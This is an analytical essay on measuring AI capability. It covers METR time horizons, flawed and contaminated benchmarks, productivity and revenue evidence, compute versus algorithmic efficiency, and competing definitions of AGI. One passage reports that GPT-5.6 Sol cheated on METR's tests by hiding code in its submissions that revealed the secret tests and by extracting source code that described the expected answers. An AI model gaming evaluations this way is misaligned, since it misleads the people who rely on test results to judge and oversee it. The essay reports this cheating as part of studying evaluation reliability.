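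In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls METR's tasks contrived and the sample of people it timed small and biased towards METR's peers. He adds that the tasks rarely involve other people or scarce resources, or penalize a single mistake, which METR acknowledges. A biased sample affects the level of the horizons more than the trend. If everyone METR hired took twice as long as a typical expert, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the trend as well, and that is harder to rule out. When METR (2026) expanded its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest.

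### Faults in the tests

A test stops measuring ability well when models pass nearly all of it. METR needs some tasks that a model fails, because otherwise it can't fix the upper end of the curve. Lee reports that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR's range for its horizon ran from 5 hours to 66. In May, METR could give only a lower limit of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of the 228 tasks in use then took people 16 hours or longer. A reader can spot this problem from a very wide error range, or from several companies' models all scoring within a point or two of 100%.

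Other tests mark some correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real faults from public software projects and checks its repairs with automatic tests. OpenAI paid programmers to screen the problems in 2024, but in February 2026 it audited 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. A model that scores well above 84% has therefore probably guessed requirements that the problems never stated, or had the answers in its training data. OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later that year it audited that one too. The usual sign of a flawed task is that good models from different companies all fail it.

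OpenAI also found that the training data for leading models included some SWE-bench Verified problems. The problems come from public software projects, so both the faults and their repairs are on the internet. One way to detect this overlap is to test a model on similar problems written after its training ended. If it scores much lower on those than on the old ones, it was probably reproducing some of the old answers from its training data.

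Models can also cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in different ways:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
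- 71 hours, presumably with the cheating attempts left out
- over 270 hours if cheating counts as success

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. METR doesn't consider any of them a reliable measure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The range is so wide partly because there were so few long tasks that a handful of attempts determined where the curve ended. Someone has to read what the model did to find this fault, because it doesn't show in a score.

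None of these faults casts doubt on the overall rise in capability. Horizons have grown roughly 600-fold, from four minutes to a working week, and when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, recent horizons fell by at most 20%. But the small differences between new models that companies like to advertise are often within the margin of error.

A repair can also pass a sound test and still be bad work. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench repairs that pass the automatic tests, because the code is poor or doesn't follow the project's conventions.

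### The same models at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) provides the most direct comparison between tests and work. It covers jobs that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on jobs that would take four to eight.

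We can use METR's formula to convert these rates into rough time horizons for real work if we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical job lengths in the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. On this estimate, the agents became much more likely to succeed at long jobs but only slightly more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are only illustrations, because the calculation uses only two success rates for each month and the figures are far shorter than the jobs they are based on. However, Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes for similar data from Google.

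Naam argues that the tests are badly misleading because the 80% horizons implied by ECI scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of this gap arises because METR's human times come from people who are new to the project, while an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference leaves the tests ahead by a factor of three or four, or about seven or eight months of progress at one doubling every four months. Without the adjustment, they are about 20 months ahead. So the models probably do improve at real work, with a delay. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is growing, which the nearly flat 80% horizon supports.

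However, researchers may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. OpenAI warns that the mix of jobs may have changed, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 25% of jobs writing code for inference systems. Some work that looked finished contained errors that took people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

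Models do worse at jobs without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the design work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

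Useful work also has to be worth its price. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR compared the costs of AI and human work on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement in speed. At that rate, the $10,000 that AI agents could spend per attempt should have bought about 4%. GPT-5.5 managed about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved no improvement. People were therefore still better value at that budget, though METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

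Studies done outside the AI companies find a large increase in activity and a much smaller one in finished products. A July 2026 study of 802 software developers by He and colleagues found that AI use was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that other programmers review. This is a real change in how people work, but a pull request can be a new feature or a corrected spelling mistake, and AI makes it easy to produce many small changes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so there is little sign that users wanted the extra software.

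Workers' estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used its best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive. In a randomised trial in early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge the time they save.

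The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects such as animations, building plans and games. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of a paid professional's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects. The median project had taken a professional about 11.5 hours. On METR's curve, a model with GPT-5's horizon at the time would finish about one in six tasks of that length, so success on software tests carried over poorly to these other kinds of work. The result predates every 2026 model, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

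Among companies, adoption of AI has spread faster than profit from it. In August 2026, McKinsey reported that 40% of businesses with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Benefits could still be growing at the companies that already had some, since a company that gains 1% counts the same as one that gains 10%. But the flat share suggests that many new adopters have yet to make money from AI or can't tell whether they have.

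### What customers' payments show

Customers spend their own money on models they find useful, so revenue avoids many of the problems with tests and surveys. According to a column in Bloomberg Opinion (2026), Anthropic told investors that its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $16.3 billion it reported for the whole first half of the year. Quarterly growth had slowed to around 50% from 140% earlier in the year. At 50% a quarter, revenue would still grow fivefold in a year, though some commentators took the slowdown as a disaster.

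Businesses probably wouldn't pay this much for systems no more useful than those of 2023. But revenue is less helpful for measuring how useful the systems are, because a business may pay for an experiment it later abandons, and money can circulate between AI companies and their suppliers.

Subsidised prices are another worry, because customers may buy something they wouldn't want at full price if investors cover part of the cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve its paying customers. This was only about 15% of its revenue, so customers as a group paid far more than it cost to run the models for them, though not enough to also cover research, training and the rest of the business. Some customers on fixed monthly plans probably also cost more than they pay. Higher prices would therefore lose Anthropic some sales, but there is no reason to think that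 most demand depends on prices below running costs.

Cheap rivals, on the other hand, make revenue understate how useful AI is. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, were only about four months behind the best closed ones on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In a survey of 200 companies cited by Bloomberg Opinion, open-weight models now account for more than a third of businesses' token use, up from 23% a year earlier. Microsoft and Meta have cut back on Claude in favour of their own systems to save money. When a company switches to a model at a fifth of the price and gets the same work done, AI revenue from that company falls by 80% even though the AI is just as useful.

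Revenue does not include free use. A student who uses a free chatbot to understand a chemistry problem may benefit much more than someone who uses it to generate jokes, but neither adds to sales. Slower revenue growth at Anthropic could therefore mean that AI is less useful than buyers hoped, or that useful AI has become cheap. Only the first would be evidence against the claim that AI has become more capable.

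### Why output lags behind test scores

Somebody has to check an AI agent's work, which reduces the time it saves. Suppose a job takes a person four hours and the agent succeeds half the time. If checking takes an hour and the person redoes every failed job, the person spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 hours per job, a saving of only 25%. If checking takes two hours, as it might with a complicated contract, the agent saves nothing. At an 80% success rate and one hour of checking, the average falls to 1.8 hours. This is why the slow growth of the 80% horizon at OpenAI matters more to an employer than the rapid growth of the 50% horizon.

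Many jobs need a success rate well above 80%. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a β of 1, its 80% horizon is ten hours, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of 24 minutes. The 24-minute figure is only an extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons and would need many more short tasks to measure them. For customers, going from 80% accuracy to 99% can take 100 times as much work as building the original system, according to an estimate from the investment firm Foundation Capital, quoted in R&D World.

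Speeding up one stage of work also leaves the other stages as they were. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a program, and that design, review, testing and approval take the rest. If AI makes coding 2.8 times faster, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 0.77 of what it was, so the team can release about 30% more programs in the same time. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found the 2.8 and 30% figures, and the 36% is an assumption chosen to fit them. A large increase in coding and a much smaller increase in releases can therefore both be real.

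Companies also have to connect a model to their records, decide what it may do without permission and work out who is responsible for its mistakes, and a better test score doesn't help with any of this. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* makes this point about Claude Mythos Preview, arguing that its results on METR's tasks would not by themselves persuade American companies to rely on it.

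Optimists reply that useful technologies have often taken decades to measurably raise output. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still drove less than 5% of American factory machinery at the end of the century. Many early adopters replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners built factories where each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work required.

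If AI follows this pattern, companies that only add a chatbot to their existing routines will gain little, and the flat profit figures from McKinsey are about what one would expect. National statistics are no better as an early guide. R&D World quotes Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, as saying that AI investment added "basically zero" to American economic growth in 2025. His remark concerns the effect of buying the equipment, though many people read it as a verdict on AI's usefulness. In calculating growth, statisticians count an imported chip as investment and then subtract it as an import, however well it works.

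The comparison with electricity explains why a useful technology might show little profit at first, but it isn't evidence that AI is useful, because a useless technology would also show little profit. The case would be stronger if companies that had reorganised their work around AI were pulling ahead of similar companies that had only bought it. Early evidence from the software studies is mixed. Developers have released more software, which they would not have done with a useless tool, but downloads have not risen much.

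## How much of the gain is due to computing power

Models became more capable in the same years that companies bought far more compute. Developers were also finding better training methods and collecting better data, so the timing alone doesn't prove that compute caused the improvement. To work out how much each factor contributed, researchers estimate how fast compute grew and how fast methods and data improved.

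### Effective compute

If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, its algorithmic efficiency has tripled. If it also trains with five times as much compute, its new model should be about as good as one trained with last year's methods and 15 times the compute. Researchers use the term *effective compute* for physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) observed that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, and that both are too large to ignore.

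Since the gains multiply, we can divide the credit with logarithms:

share due to compute = ln(compute growth) / ln(effective compute growth)

Compute's share of the gain here is ln(5)/ln(15), or 59%. Using logarithms gives the same share over any period, whereas a plain ratio of the growth factors changes with the period. That ratio is 5 to 3 over one year but 25 to 9 over two, which would make compute seem to matter more even though neither growth rate had changed.

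| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share due to compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 15 times | 59% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 47% |
| 50 times | 250 times | 29% |

The table assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite a slower rate of 4.1 times a year for notable models, which would lower the first share only to 56%. But growth varies a lot from one model to the next. OpenAI apparently used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so extra pretraining compute can't explain any of the improvement between them.

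Spending accounts for a smaller share of the gain than compute does, because chips also improve. Gundlach and colleagues put a decade of Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip performance, at a 32-fold improvement, or about 1.4-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, spending has to grow only about 3.5-fold, so its share in the first row is 47%, compared with 59% for compute.

On the other hand, the formula counts only training compute. Reasoning models get much of their advantage from writing long chains of reasoning when they answer questions, so some of the gain that the formula attributes to better methods comes from compute used after training.

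### Where the efficiency estimates come from

The figure of three times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that let efficiency improve over time. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Training became about 22,000 times more efficient over the whole period, while compute grew roughly ten-million-fold. The formula attributes 62% of the gain in those years to compute, and Ho and colleagues also concluded that compute had contributed more than better methods.

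This estimate is now mostly of historical interest, since it ends before reasoning models and covers only pretraining. It also relies on the assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, its first author, admits in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this assumption was false. A critic argues that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, an argument Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

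The figure of six times a year uses the method behind the ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described each model with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

- k is how much capability extra compute buys.
- b is the quality of the methods and data.

To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but had the same methods and data. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that improvement with compute alone would take about six times as much compute each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

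The estimated share of the gain due to compute is very sensitive to k. If extra compute seems to add little capability, better methods must account for more of the improvement. The Llama 2 models alone imply that efficiency grows fourfold a year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range runs from a factor of 1 (no growth), in which case compute accounts for all of the gain, to a factor of 50, in which case it accounts for 29%. These estimates depend on twelve models from one company.

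Some larger estimates measure something different. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each score level on a standard index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

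Each of these lines depends on a handful of models, and the individual results range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Ho shows how the method can go wrong with the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would be a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. A commenter on Scher's post also objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks. Still, when the two compared forecasts for the following year, the commenter's implied a reduction of about 13-fold, which Scher also considered quite likely.

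Catching up is easier than leading partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called *distillation*. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Estimates of catch-up leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so the 29% in the last row of the table is a poor guide to what improves the leading models.

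Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, across all stages of training, is ten times a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 was about four times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. At ten times a year, compute accounts for 41% of the gain. Across Ho's likely range, that share falls from 70% at 2 times a year to 29% at 50.

### Better data

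"Algorithmic efficiency" is a slightly misleading name, because much of the gain may come from better training text. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests.

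With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Patel and Han warn that carefully filtered text may have less of an advantage in large models, which can also learn from worse text.

Making both changes together multiplied efficiency by only 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, although multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Using 1.57 in the formula raises compute's share of the gain to 78%. But these were small pretraining runs on public text, so they don't measure whatever the leading companies have learned in private or the gains from reasoning training.

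Good data costs money too. Ho says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on it, including the practice tasks that models attempt in reasoning training. Developers also use large models to write new training text, which takes compute. Progress from data therefore weakens the case that compute was the main cause of the gain much more than it weakens the case that spending was.

### Gains that appear only at scale

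Most estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing two language model designs. An *LSTM*, the older design, processes text in order and carries forward a running summary. The *transformer*, which has replaced it in nearly all current language models, can access every earlier token directly.

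They began with a small transformer and swapped its newer components for older ones. Most of these components made less than a twofold difference in the compute needed. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, had the same effect as using 7.9 times as much compute, well short of the 21.7 times they got by multiplying the individual gains.

Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one, because the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. If these trends hold at larger scales, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs. At the 2023 scale of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, an LSTM would have needed about 350 times as much compute as even an early version of the transformer.

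Using these curves and some estimates from other research, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency rose 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, 88% of this gain came from two changes, the transformer and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both improve efficiency more in larger training runs. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

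If they are right, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between computing power and algorithms. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but most of its value appeared only when companies trained much larger models. The extra compute used to train those models would have achieved far less with LSTMs.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which design newer models are compared with. One common improvement to the transformer, using only some of the model's parameters for each token, roughly halves the compute needed at any scale. Even if nobody invents anything new, the efficiency of this improved transformer rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM as training runs grow, but it stays the same relative to an ordinary transformer.

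These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the 2023 scale. A small error in the slope would change the 3,360 figure enormously, and more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs. The general pattern is easier to believe, since the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the experiments.

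### The case against compute as the main cause

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She had raised the same doubt in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), an essay on laws that single out models above a certain amount of compute. She says much recent progress came from techniques that add little training compute, such as teaching models to follow instructions, distillation and step-by-step reasoning.

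Hooker's evidence includes small models that outperform much larger, older ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a commentary on her essay, she found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

But training compute depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama-3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B. Llama-3 8B therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, with 1/22 of the parameters.

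A fivefold saving in less than a year is still impressive. It supports Hooker's claim that methods matter, but it doesn't show that compute had stopped helping. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 at the same time, and it did better on standard tests than the 8-billion-parameter one. A developer with a better method can usually get an even better model by using that method with more compute.

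The most famous example of a cheap model is V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Weeks later, it released a reasoning model built on V3 that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. Many people compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending and concluded that the billions were unnecessary.

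DeepSeek said that the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the later reasoning training. If DeepSeek's final run took a share of research compute spending similar to the 9.6% to 22.6% that Denain and Wu found at other companies, the research compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. The fairest comparison for the $5.6 million is the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on all its final runs in 2024. DeepSeek's model was still remarkably cheap, but the gap is much smaller than headlines implied.

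Other developers that publish their models have also stayed close to the leaders. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models lagged by four months in the first half of 2026, with an average gap of 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so the four-month figure may understate the lag. By either measure, no developer has gained a lead of several years from a large computing budget.

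A large budget does not guarantee a good model either. In spring 2026, Second Thoughts judged that only five companies could afford to develop a leading model, and that Meta, xAI and Google were spending heavily without success. Google has since done much better with Gemini 4 Carbon, but Meta is still a counterexample for the period up to that spring. Epoch AI's rough estimates give Meta's AI laboratory about as much compute at the end of 2025 as Anthropic, which was competing for the lead. Second Thoughts attributed Meta's failure to dysfunction and changes of leadership.

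*Scale vs. Efficiency* quotes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as saying that the company had "a fraction of what our competitors have had in terms of compute and capital". She added that it had still had the best models for most of the past several years. She was describing her own company, and it has since committed some $900 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for compute, which suggests that its managers don't expect good methods to be enough.

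### Why compute may deserve more credit

Developers also use compute to find better methods through experiments, and small experiments can't always replace large ones. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

The formula does not count this experimental compute. If half of the gain in efficiency, measured in logarithms, required large experiments, compute's share would rise from 59% to 80% with efficiency growing threefold a year, and from 47% to 74% with sixfold growth. Nobody has measured the proportion, so half is only an illustration. It may be too high, because some of the best ideas have needed very little compute. Google's researchers, for example, trained the best version of the original transformer on eight chips in three and a half days.

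The success of cheap followers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Besides skipping some of the leader's experiments, a follower can train on the leader's output. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If followers depend on leaders, we can't infer from the cost of a follower's model how cheaply the leader could have made its own. However, Z.ai, also a follower, spent about the same share of its research spending on final training runs as OpenAI did, so there is little evidence that followers can skip most of the experiments.

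The newest leading models probably used the largest training runs yet, though their developers rarely publish the sizes. Larger runs would be consistent with the fall in OpenAI's log-perplexity in 2026, but Microsoft's small training run for MAI-2 Base suggests that better methods and data also contributed a lot to the gains.

For leading models, the most plausible estimates are that efficiency grows about three to ten times a year, which implies that training compute accounts for 41% to 59% of the gain. Including the compute used for experiments and inference would raise that share. Spending on compute was therefore probably a major cause of the gain, as were better methods, but the evidence is too weak to say which contributed more.

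### Experiments that would separate the causes

A better answer would need two kinds of model that companies have little reason to build. One would use old methods with today's amount of compute, and the other would use new methods with the amount used in the past. Most of the gain would be due to compute if the first model achieved most of it, and to better methods if the second did. If neither came close, the gain would depend on having both, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

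The easier comparison is between old and new methods at the same scale. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does substantially better on exam questions. Ho calculates from this that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year. However, OpenAI has not ruled out distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one and so benefits from the larger model's compute.

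Examples of old methods at a new scale are harder to find, because no company wants to spend a billion dollars on a model that it expects to be worse than its current one. But a smaller version would be affordable. At Denain and Wu's prices and rates of utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost between about $1.2 million and $5.6 million. Such a run would be 100,000 times the size of Patel and Han's biggest runs and about three times the size of GPT-3's.

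Even then, there would be too little old data. The 2019 text in Patel and Han's experiment contains only about 9 billion tokens, and a well-balanced run of 10^24 FLOP would need nearly 2 trillion. Training would have to repeat the text about 200 times, and repeating text much more than four times brings little benefit. Researchers could instead apply the 2019 rules for choosing text to a newer and larger copy of the web. This would test old methods on some new data, but it would be much closer to the missing experiment than anything available now.

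## Which definition of general intelligence to apply

More compute and better methods have made models more capable, but whether these models are generally intelligent depends partly on the definition, because a system can meet one definition of AGI and fail another. Some definitions measure paid work, and others measure success in any environment, speed of learning or a list of human mental abilities.

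### Outperforming people at work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare this with Google DeepMind's definition, AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's definition is stricter in one respect, because a system must outperform humans rather than only match them.

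Good puzzle scores can't satisfy the Charter's definition, but it doesn't specify how to measure "most" work. In an economy with ten lawyers who earn $300,000 each and 90 care workers who earn $30,000 each, an AI that outperforms all of the lawyers and none of the care workers would cover 53% of the work by wages but only 10% by number of workers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses wages in his "Economic Turing Test". An AI passes for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI, and the threshold is half of all jobs weighted by money. The problem with this measure is that wages change. If AI made legal work cheaper and the lawyers' share of wages fell, the same AI could drop below the threshold even though its abilities hadn't changed.

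Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objects to using economic value at all. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), she says that it depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that it leaves out things like care and ethical judgement.

Companies can also define AGI for business purposes. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. A company could earn that much from a narrow product that everyone needs, so profit is an even worse measure of generality than work is.

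### Success in every environment

In 2007, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter reduced about 70 existing definitions to one sentence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, quote it: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter also turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

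- π is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a chess opponent, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more.
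- Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 5, 10 and 20 bits. Their weights would be 1/32, 1/1,024 and about 1/1,000,000. An agent that earns full reward in the simplest environment and none in the others scores 0.031. An agent that earns half the reward in the simplest and full reward in the other two scores only 0.017. The full formula sums over infinitely many environments, so an agent can't score well by mastering just one, but the example shows how strongly the formula favours simple environments.

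The formula is precise, and it doesn't assume that an intelligent agent resembles a person. But nobody can calculate the score, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The lengths of these programs also depend on the programming language. The formula gives a degree of intelligence with no pass mark, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular model is an AGI.

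### LeCun's objection

No agent could do well in every environment, so Yann LeCun objects to the term AGI itself. He says that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that people think it is general only because they can't imagine most of the problems they are unable to solve.

A simple count supports him. A rule that turns a light on or off according to three switches must set the light for each of eight combinations, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. With 20 switches, the number of possible rules has more than 300,000 digits. A person could learn only a tiny fraction of them, mostly those with some simple pattern.

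Majumdar (2026) makes a similar argument formally in *The Relativity of AGI*. He argues that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. He also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system. For example, if the rules allow failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 4.9%, a slight increase in the share of tasks it tends to fail is enough to disqualify it. The same is true of any test with a pass mark, such as a driving test.

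LeCun's point counts against *universal* intelligence, which few people mean by AGI, as Hassabis has replied. A person can learn to farm, trade shares or fly a helicopter, and a chess engine can't, so the distinction is still useful. But LeCun and Majumdar are right that "general" has to mean general over some stated range of tasks, which in practice is usually the range people can do.

### How quickly a system learns

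Chollet proposed a different measure in 2019, in the paper that introduced ARC-AGI. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Suppose two systems play a new card game equally well, but one needed 20 practice games and the other needed two million. The first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

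Fletcher and Khan explain that he doesn't measure skill directly because a developer can "buy" skill with enough training data. This reasoning is the best answer to the worry that good scores may only reflect what a model's training covered.

Chollet's definition requires deciding what a system already knew, but doesn't settle that question in a way everybody accepts. A language model is trained on trillions of tokens before it is given a new game. If that training is like a person's schooling, the model is a very slow learner. If it is more like evolution, which prepared human brains over millions of years, the fair comparison starts after pretraining, and the model may learn quickly.

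### Levels of depth and breadth

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, suggested in 2023 that people stop looking for a single threshold. They rate *depth*, how well a system performs, separately from *breadth*, how wide a range of tasks it handles. Their levels of depth are:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
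- Expert: better than 90% of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: better than 99%
- Superhuman: better than everyone

"Levels of AGI" rates systems on both performance and generality. A system can be Superhuman and narrow, like a chess engine, or Emerging and general, which is how the paper classified ChatGPT in 2023. The level closest to what most people mean by AGI is Competent AGI, which requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and those tasks must include learning new skills.

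This scheme ends many arguments, because one person can call a system "Emerging", another can call it "not Competent", and both can be right. However, as Fletcher and Khan note, it doesn't specify which tasks count or how to sample them. A model might be Expert at 40 tasks out of 100, Competent at 20 and below Competent at the rest. It is a Competent AGI if "most" tasks means more than half, but only an Emerging one if "most" means 90%.

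### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does specify the tasks. It defines an AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of research on human ability tests. The paper divides intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and an AGI would score 100%.

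| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
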